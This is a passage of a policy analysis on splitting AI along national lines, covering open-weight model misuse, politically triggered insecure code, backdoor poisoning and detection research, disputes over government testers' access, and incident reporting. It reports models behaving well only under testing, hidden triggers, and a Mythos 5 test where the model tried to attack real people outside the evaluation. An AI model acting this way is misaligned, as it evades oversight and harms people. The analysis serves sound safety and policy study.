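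A company that hosts a model can block that technique and add filters. Nobody can impose such filters on users who download the weights, and those users can also train the refusals out of the model. This is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss as well as GLM-5.2, so the danger comes from open weights more than from China.

How much the criminals gain depends on the model's ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits. The model scored 32.2% on a benchmark of exploit writing, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Still, in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take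 a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into.

### Slanted answers and insecure code

Political slant depends heavily on the language used. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures are not comparable with those from the earlier DeepSeek evaluation because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. Someone in Sydney who uses the model in Chinese is therefore much more exposed to the slant than a colleague who uses it in English.

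Slant may also affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike prepared 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of an instruction telling the model whom it was working for, for example "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The instruction did not change what the code had to do. CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each version, a total of 30,250 requests per model, and another AI model graded the answers for security.

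When the instruction contained no sensitive words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The share was 27.2% when CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, which CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50%. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 answers with vulnerable code. With so many versions to compare, at least one could show a gap of that size by chance.

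The wider pattern is better evidence, as CrowdStrike found statistically significant drops in the security of R1's code when prompts included any of several terms, among them Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 several times to build a complete web application for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe flaws. The flaws were much milder when it asked for a football fan club's website instead.

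The AI grader is a weakness in the study. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its errors could produce a gap like the one for Tibet if it graded answers more harshly when they mentioned sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike also sells security products, though it published its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

If the effect is real, it may not be sabotage. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and more likely that the effect is an accident of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". A model trained to treat certain groups as bad may behave badly in general when those groups come up, a side effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after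 planning the whole program. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so the refusals came from the model and not from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

CrowdStrike warns that other models may have similar biases triggered by different words. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) discusses CrowdStrike's findings alongside political slant in Grok, the American model from Elon Musk's xAI. Excluding Chinese models would not give users neutral ones.

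### How easily someone can plant a backdoor

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor by putting poisoned documents in the model's training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models very difficult to poison.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison the models at every size, although the largest training set was more than 40 times as big as the smallest. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many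 as their largest model, so the result may not hold exactly for models in everyday use.

The study is more relevant to attacks by outsiders than to attacks by a state that can give orders to an AI company, because the company controls all of its own training data and can use as many poisoned documents as it needs. Anyone who can get a few hundred documents onto the web might be able to poison a model, and American developers train on the web too. A ban on Chinese models would not remove a backdoor that someone else had planted in an American one.

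### How well testers can find one

Ordinary safety tests can miss a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that the trigger can be as innocent as the current year, so a model can behave well throughout testing and misbehave after release. Researchers have therefore developed methods that look for the trigger or examine what happens inside the model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that extracts poisoned examples a model has memorized, then looks for phrases that recur in them. When the planted behaviour was a fixed response, the method detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a method with a false alarm rate of 20% would still pass this test about one time in 18. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies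 more, the method recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

Other methods give less complete answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found prompts closely related to hidden triggers in two models without setting off the backdoors. An inspector would learn where to look but not what the model would do. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues at the French research institute Inria planted a harmless trigger that made models switch from English to French or German. Some patterns of internal activity reliably revealed the trigger, but suppressing them rarely stopped the switch, while suppressing other patterns did. Detecting a backdoor and disabling it may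 therefore be separate problems.

The newest work, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), examines model weights for triggers added when someone trains an existing model further. This could help inspectors check the many adapted copies of Chinese models in circulation. It may help less if the original developer planted the trigger, because an inspector might have no clean version for comparison.

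Nearly all of these tests use small models in which the researchers planted the backdoor themselves. A method that works on a model with 14 billion parameters may be too slow or unreliable on one with several hundred billion, and an intelligence service would presumably hide its trigger more carefully than academics do.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate state backdoor in any released model, Chinese or American. The hidden code in Claude Code does not count, because it was in the program around the model. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a carefully hidden trigger could escape all the tests in CAISI's published evaluations, which measured ability, cost, hijacking, safeguards and slant.

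### What each remedy removes

The table separates hijacking from misuse, because they have different victims and respond to different remedies.

| Danger | Full ban | Government-only ban | Running the weights locally | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data goes to the supplier's country | Removes it | Removes it for officials | Removes it | Shows where an app sends data, but not what happens to it later |
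| Hostile text hijacks the model | Helps if the replacement is more resistant | The same, for officials | No effect by itself | Identifies the weakest models |
| Criminals misuse the model | Almost no effect | No effect | Makes misuse easier | Warns defenders what to expect |
| Slanted answers | Removes one country's slant | The same, for officials | Little effect without retraining | Measures it, language by language |
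| Planted backdoor | Removes it from foreign models only | Protects the likeliest targets | Limits the damage | Finds some, but cannot rule one out |

A full ban does almost nothing to prevent misuse because criminals will ignore it, and the models' weights remain available in other countries. Running the weights locally makes misuse easier because no supplier is watching. With a hosted model, the supplier can at least close a hacker's account.

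A hospital that moves a model to its own servers can add filters and control which files and networks the model may use, though the model itself is no better at resisting a hostile email. The same precautions limit the damage from a backdoor. If someone triggered a backdoor in a model that summarizes notes on a machine with no outside connection, the model might write a false summary, but it couldn't send the notes to anyone.

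A model also keeps its slant when it is moved, because the slant is in the weights. Further training can reduce it, at some cost, but someone must then check that the retrained model is more neutral.

Even a ban limited to government is useful against backdoors, because a state that planted one would probably aim it at ministries and armed forces rather than at ordinary users. Such a ban would still leave power companies and hospitals exposed, along with any agency that unknowingly bought an American product built on a banned model.

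For most organizations, running the weights locally removes the best documented danger and still lets them use a cheap and capable model. A full ban adds protection mainly against slanted output and against a backdoor nobody has found. That is a weak reason to forbid a whole country to use a model, but a much better one to keep foreign models out of a defence ministry, which can afford an alternative and would suffer badly if the fear proved justified.

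### Who does the testing

CAISI has an obvious interest in finding Chinese models worse than American ones. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI and now calls it CAISSI, lists working with leading American developers among the office's duties. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

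Some of CAISI's choices favour American models. In the GLM-5.2 tests of hijacking and safeguards, the American models had their developers' additional filters switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI disclosed this and had a reason for it, since a company that downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters. But the results reflect how the models are supplied as much as which country they come from. CAISI's slant test also covers only the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so it cannot detect an American slant.

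Other CAISI results went against its interest. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack and that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it reported that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put that model about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which makes its figure more believable. It kept some tasks secret so that developers couldn't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its work.

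Evaluators elsewhere have broadly supported CAISI's findings on hacking ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion in its own narrow tests. Britain is a close American ally, so its agreement is less independent than, say, India's would be. Japan's AI safety institute has also tested Z.ai's models, and reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). None of this outside work confirms CAISI's findings on hijacking or slant.

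Chinese evaluations of American models deserve the same questions about who paid for them, which version they tested, whether its safeguards were on and whether anyone else can repeat the work. The Chinese ministry's warning about Claude Code met these standards fairly well, because others could check it against the versions it named.

American officials can inspect a Chinese open-weight model for a backdoor much more closely than Chinese officials can inspect Claude. A Chinese laboratory would have more difficulty testing Claude than CAISI had testing GLM-5.2, because it would have to reach Claude through a relay and would not know whether the relay or Anthropic had altered the answers. Claude's weights are also not public, so the laboratory could not use any detection method that needs them or the model's internal activity.

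## What separation does to joint testing and agreements on AI safety

A Chinese laboratory has to test Claude through a relay, but Anthropic has usually given British government testers its new models directly, before release. In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to delay the British testers' access. It dropped the request within weeks, but the episode is useful evidence on whether dividing AI along national lines makes joint safety work harder.

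Separation could deprive foreign testers of the models they want to test. Governments may then stop trusting one another's results because they can't repeat the tests. A country that fears being cut off may also build its own frontier models, which adds another party to any later agreement. If every pair of countries with frontier models had to negotiate mutual inspections, two countries would need one arrangement, five would need ten, and ten would need 45.

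But separation could also help. If countries use different suppliers, no single supplier's failure affects them all. A state with its own models and computers has something to bargain with. A few allies can agree on rules faster than 190 governments can, and rivals who frighten each other sometimes start talking, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

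The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that after the June order, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations but still let the institute test it. So British testers were using the model in July, while most of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting to regain access. The testers could also publish unwelcome findings. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that month in which the model tried to attack real people outside the evaluation.

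This access was voluntary, and it soon became less reliable. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organizations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, and British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist.

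Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to a Politico report relayed by Reuters in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated purpose was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in those systems, provided the review is quick. But a US official quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) also gave a reason unrelated to security: "Because they're American companies".

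Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that this request led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before the request became public, and it is unclear when the White House first made the request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration was again allowing American developers to give the institute early access to their models (Rozen (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Butcher credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

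The direct harm was small. The institute missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release, but it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out on 3 September. Uncertainty about access may do more damage. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already criticized "recurring flip-flopping" in July. By mid-October Washington had changed the terms of foreign access five times in four months, which makes planning hard for an institute that has to hire specialists and build tests well in advance.

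An American review would not fully replace the British one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the handling of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory so that institutes would not depend on companies' goodwill. Such a law in Britain would probably work for products on sale there. It would do less for a model like Mythos, because its maker can decline to offer it in Britain.

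### The EU agency's three-month wait

Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos after a meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and ENISA had no active access at that point, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were still discussing terms when the US order arrived two weeks later.

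AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was 104 days after the San Francisco meeting, and the American controls had been in force for only 18 of those days. The controls may have delayed access for longer than that, because Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for approved American organizations after they ended. But Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also describes months of wrangling over what kind of access ENISA should have.

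OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had previously given the agency another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The two therefore presumably had working arrangements in place. The lack of such arrangements for Mythos probably delayed access at least as much as the order did.

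| Model | UK AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Published test results in April | No access in early June |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Testing it by July | Testing it in September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Not before release | No access in September |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Tested before release | Within about a week of release |

Europe's bargaining power may have played a part. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it was prepared to ask for access to models if necessary. It is unclear whether any of this influenced Anthropic. If it did, the EU's bargaining power came from its laws and the size of its market, since it had no comparable model to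 trade.

ENISA's access is limited to defensive use. Neither side has said which version of the safeguards the agency is testing. This matters because a model with its filters switched off can behave very differently from the one customers use.

The Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, published in July, is supposed to make such negotiations less improvised. It aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create "structured" access, in which approved users can work with a powerful model under agreed conditions. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are drawing up a blueprint for this. They are also building a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and expect to have it ready by the end of 2026. The platform should spare the EU from having to arrange secure access before testing can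 start, as it had to in June, but it does not oblige Anthropic to supply a model or Washington to permit it.

### Results that others cannot check

Access also affects whether governments believe one another. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a reassuring result may mean only that the model behaved well during the test. To rule this out, a foreign government needs to know how the tests worked and, ideally, to repeat them.

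The US government has made this harder. According to Fortune, the White House had no plans in August to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and only companies that might join the voluntary process would know the details. In June, people familiar with the matter had questioned whether CAISI could keep publishing its findings, after an executive order gave similar work to a new group (Gizmodo).

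CAISI later published its joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the British institute, so the two governments could still test a Chinese model together. But if Washington publishes its tests of Chinese models and keeps its vetting of American ones secret, other governments will have good reason to discount both.

Company secrecy adds to the problem of secrecy between countries. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's report on its own tests, partly because the results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software and proprietary methods. That would have been true without the June order, but with both models switched off, outsiders could not even try them.

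Sharing results also requires some agreement on what they mean. Guo and Zhang's analysis of official texts suggests that American, European and Chinese officials use "safety" differently. The British institute would learn little about the risks it studies from a test of whether a model's answers threaten social stability.

### What the institutes' network has done

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024, with the United States as its main promoter. According to UK AISI, its ten members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China has never been a member, although it has research bodies that call themselves AI safety institutes. India is not a member either, even though it hosted the 2026 international AI summit.

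The members have run joint tests to check whether they can measure the same thing in the same way. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with help from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. Foreign partners are particularly useful for this kind of test, because a tester in London may not notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili. The page does not list the United States as a participant. It first appeared three weeks after President Trump took office, so his policies may not be the reason.

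Britain, Singapore and Japan also led an exercise on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks (Australian government, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

The United States stayed in the network under Trump but helped change its direction. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. According to the UK government, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name at that meeting and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In February 2026, CAISI said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement, and noted that the San Diego consensus reflected much of its own work.

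That consensus led to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that NAAIMES published in July. It gives members common advice on tasks such as defining an evaluation's purpose and choosing suitable tests. Ten members went from a first consensus to a published guide in about seven months, during which the United States cut off and restored foreign access to two models. This is decent evidence that a small group can agree quickly and that technical cooperation can survive a political quarrel.

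A guide to good testing is the easiest kind of agreement to reach because it does not require anyone to hand over an unreleased model. The network does not decide who gets access to those models. The British institute and ENISA each had to arrange it with the companies themselves. ENISA's arrangement with Anthropic took more than three months, even though it needed only one company's consent and, for part of that time, one government's.

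### The International AI Safety Report

China takes part in another joint project that the US government has stepped back from. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, to give them a shared account of AI's capabilities and risks. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of the panel that advised on the February 2026 edition. The report lists China, India, the EU and the UK among them, but not the United States, which had nominated an expert for the first edition.

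American researchers and companies are still heavily involved. The contributors include people from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on drafts. The Chinese government nominated a panel member, and two Tsinghua University professors served as senior advisers, but the list of industry reviewers includes no Chinese AI developer.

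The loss is therefore more political than scientific. The report can still describe American models accurately, perhaps better than Chinese ones. But it makes no policy recommendations, and it helps in a negotiation mainly by letting governments start from facts they have already accepted. The American government has less reason to feel bound by a text it did not help oversee.

### One failure or several

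Whether separation limits damage depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each supplier of frontier models has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the whole world relies on one supplier, everyone has a 5% chance of being hit at once. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all of them fail in the same year falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 14%.

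Three suppliers are clearly better in an access cut-off or a technical breakdown, because customers of the other two can carry on. The June order, for example, disabled Anthropic's two models everywhere but left OpenAI's and Moonshot's running. If the failure is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that its developer can no longer control, the harm may reach everyone whichever supplier caused it. In that case, the relevant figure is 14%, and more suppliers make the world less safe unless competition or better oversight makes each of them more careful.

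The suppliers may not be independent either. If Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's answers, as the American agencies allege, some of Claude's faults may have passed to the Chinese models. Countries would then have taken on the risks of several developers without gaining much variety.

It is too early to say how many more countries will build frontier models because of the June order. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia, and argues that they strengthened the political case for European developers such as France's Mistral. This is evidence of motivation to build such models, but a country without enough chips or engineers could hardly have trained a rival to Mythos in the six months since the order.

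### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have held talks on AI while restricting each other's technology. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, 19 months after Washington limited sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese delegation protested against those limits, and the meeting produced no announced agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls hindered the talks but did not make agreement impossible, though this agreement was relatively easy to make because neither country had to let the other inspect anything.

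In 2026 AI companies became part of trade bargaining between the United States and China. Washington held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions, and Beijing suspended measures against American entities under a deal reached in trade talks. These concessions may make it easier to discuss safety later, but they don't give either country's testers access to the other's models.

There is little sign that fear of powerful models has brought China and the United States closer together. Beijing's reported worry that Washington might use Mythos against China coincided with discussions about withholding Chinese models from foreigners. A frightened government may decide to negotiate, but it can protect itself more quickly by acting alone, because it doesn't need anyone else's consent.

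China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials have suggested basing in Shanghai. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) presents it as part of China's contribution to a UN-centred system. The report argues that export controls and "technological blockades" leave countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. It comes from the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, although one of its two leaders works at Cambridge.

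Zeng and colleagues cite outside research for their claim that controls can erode the lead of the country imposing them, but none for their claim about willingness to cooperate. The Chinese protest in Geneva supports the second claim. However, China accepted an agreement on nuclear weapons and a place on the Safety Report's panel while the chip controls were in force, which counts against any strong version of that claim.

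### A coalition of allies

A coalition whose members share access to powerful models would be a middle option between national control and a worldwide body. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for one when they joined G7 leaders for a working lunch in France in June, around the time of the US order. According to the German Marshall Fund, they wanted the United States to lead it, with binding rules and safety standards. Members would get structured access to advanced models, keep chips from adversaries and work together on the dangers of AI in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence.

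This would suit the companies, because they would keep their customers in allied countries and the chip controls would hold back their Chinese competitors. But the proposal would also impose binding rules on the companies and make foreign testers less dependent on their goodwill.

The German Marshall Fund favours a similar coalition and suggests starting with a transatlantic working group on frontier AI. The United States and the EU have already committed in their trade framework to pursue an agreement on recognizing each other's cybersecurity rules, and the group could be attached to that effort. Its job would be to settle disputes over access before they turned into a crisis. It would need a duty to consult in advance, because the June order came about a day after Amazon's warning, too soon for a committee that meets every few months to intervene.

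An older plan shows how such a club might enforce its rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the institutes' network grow into an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check whether each country properly regulated its frontier developers, and countries that failed would be barred from importing advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies make what the chip industry needs. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, while the dual-use goods on the nuclear control list have six to 59 manufacturers each.

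Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for enormous computing power. Distillation has a similar effect. Washington has also weakened China's incentive to accept inspectors in return for chips by agreeing to consider sales of H200 chips case by case, since a country that can buy chips through an ordinary licence has less reason to make that trade.

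The biggest objection to any allied coalition is that it leaves out China, the country whose cooperation matters most. A coalition could agree on excellent safeguards for American models while criminals downloaded Chinese ones. The objection grows stronger as Chinese models improve. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark the day it was released, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. David Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if America slows down.

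Belfield would have allies build joint institutions first and then use them to negotiate agreements with adversaries, leaving China until last. This would give the allies common standards to offer and let them negotiate as a group. But China would be asked to accept rules written without it, by a group that had been denying it chips. Beijing might well prefer to start its own organization, and if that second bloc used different tests, bringing the two sides together would be harder than if China had not formed a bloc.

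Limited cooperation with China can begin before the coalition is complete. Both sides could exchange test methods or warn each other about a dangerous capability without sharing model weights. Butcher reports that Britain has promised to seek common international safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. China and the United States both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus, and Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

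## What separation does to the sharing of incident reports

Even allied governments have few established ways to warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous. An incident report is a structured account of a failure, misuse or breach involving an AI system, sent to an authority or to other defenders. In 2026 some of these reports took months to reach the people who needed them, though borders caused less of the delay than one might expect.

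### From a developer's logs to a hospital abroad

Suppose an AI agent that a Californian company is testing breaks into a hospital in Lyon. The company first has to notice the break-in, which is hard if it holds millions of records of its agents' work that nobody has read. It then has to tell the hospital, though its lawyers may worry that the hospital will sue. If the incident is significant, EU law gives the hospital 24 hours to send the French authorities an early warning. France can then alert other governments, which can alert their own hospitals.

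If each of these five steps succeeds four times in five, only about a third of incidents will reach hospitals in other countries.

Privacy law can delay the sharing of staff login records, but it usually doesn't prevent an organization from describing the attack. Export controls have been less of an obstacle since 2017, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates such controls, agreed to exempt the disclosure of software flaws and the response to incidents from its rules on hacking tools. Distrust is harder to remove. Anyone holding a report may withhold it because the next recipient could use it to attack, sue or embarrass someone.

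### Who has to report, and to whom

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national authority where the incident happened | 2 to 15 days | Depends on high-risk rules that the EU has put off, mostly until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
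| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | A national response team and ENISA | 24 hours for an early warning | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| OECD common framework | Anyone who adopts it | No fixed recipient | None | Voluntary |
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Any company that chooses to | The US government or other companies | None | Expires on 11 December 2026 |
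| China's 2021 rule on flaws | Makers of network products | The industry ministry | 48 hours | In force since September 2021 |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report such incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets fixed deadlines. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

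These duties may miss the kind of incident that caused the most alarm in 2026. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several of the year's runaway agents were working inside laboratories. The UK AI Security Institute warned in its *Incident Report* that harm can come from agents in internal research as well as from people misusing public models. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to pass reports to governments outside the EU.

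The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers a standard form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The form covers what happened, who was harmed, how badly, and what kind of system was involved. French and Korean officials could therefore compare cases without first agreeing on definitions. The form requires little technical detail, so it should be fairly safe to send abroad. But it has no deadline, and no office is obliged to read it.

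### An American law that keeps nearly expiring

Reporting under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is voluntary. The Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with the US government or with one another, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It also protects them from antitrust claims.

The Act lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown. It would have lapsed again at the end of September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). Industry groups and federal officials had warned that companies would share less without it. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether sharing fell during the 2025 lapse.

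In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill. They call renewal urgent because of AI (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul's insistence that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, which is unrelated to AI or foreigners. Paul chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

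Renewing the Act would still not protect companies that share reports with foreign governments, because the Act does not cover those recipients. An American company that sends a warning directly to the Australian government, for example, does so without the Act's protection. It can tell the US government instead and hope that officials pass the warning on.

### China's 48 hours

Since 1 September 2021, companies that make network products in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The same rule generally forbids anyone to publish a flaw before a patch is ready. It also forbids sending details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in an American company's hospital software may therefore tell the company, but not a hospital in Lyon that uses the software.

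An early case showed how seriously the ministry took being among the first to know about flaws. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program built into a huge number of servers, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it, as security researchers everywhere are taught to do. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

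Beijing can defend the rule on ordinary grounds. A government cannot protect its own networks from flaws it doesn't know about, and a ban on early publication keeps criminals from learning of them. But Chinese intelligence services are suspected of reading the reports and using the flaws before anyone repairs them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of hand* (2023), traced the reports and found that the ministry's database feeds organizations that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft had observed in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rule was a likely reason.

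This evidence is circumstantial. It shows that spies can probably see the reports, which is worrying in itself, but it does not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. The increase Microsoft saw could also be due to hackers becoming more skilled or defenders getting better at spotting them.

Europe now has a milder version of the same rule. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning to the authorities only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a spy would learn much less from these warnings. Even so, more than 50 security experts objected to a draft in 2023, partly because governments would hold a running list of unpatched flaws.

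### Microsoft stops sending the recipe

Microsoft tells security companies around the world about flaws in its products up to two weeks before it releases patches, so that they can prepare protections. About a dozen of these companies were Chinese. In July 2025 hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, broke into more than 400 organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft saw the first attempts on 7 July, after it had shared details of the flaws with the security companies and a day before it released its first patches.

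Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked information about software flaws. In August it told Bloomberg that it would stop sending "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, to companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government. Those companies would get a general written description instead, at the same time as the patch.

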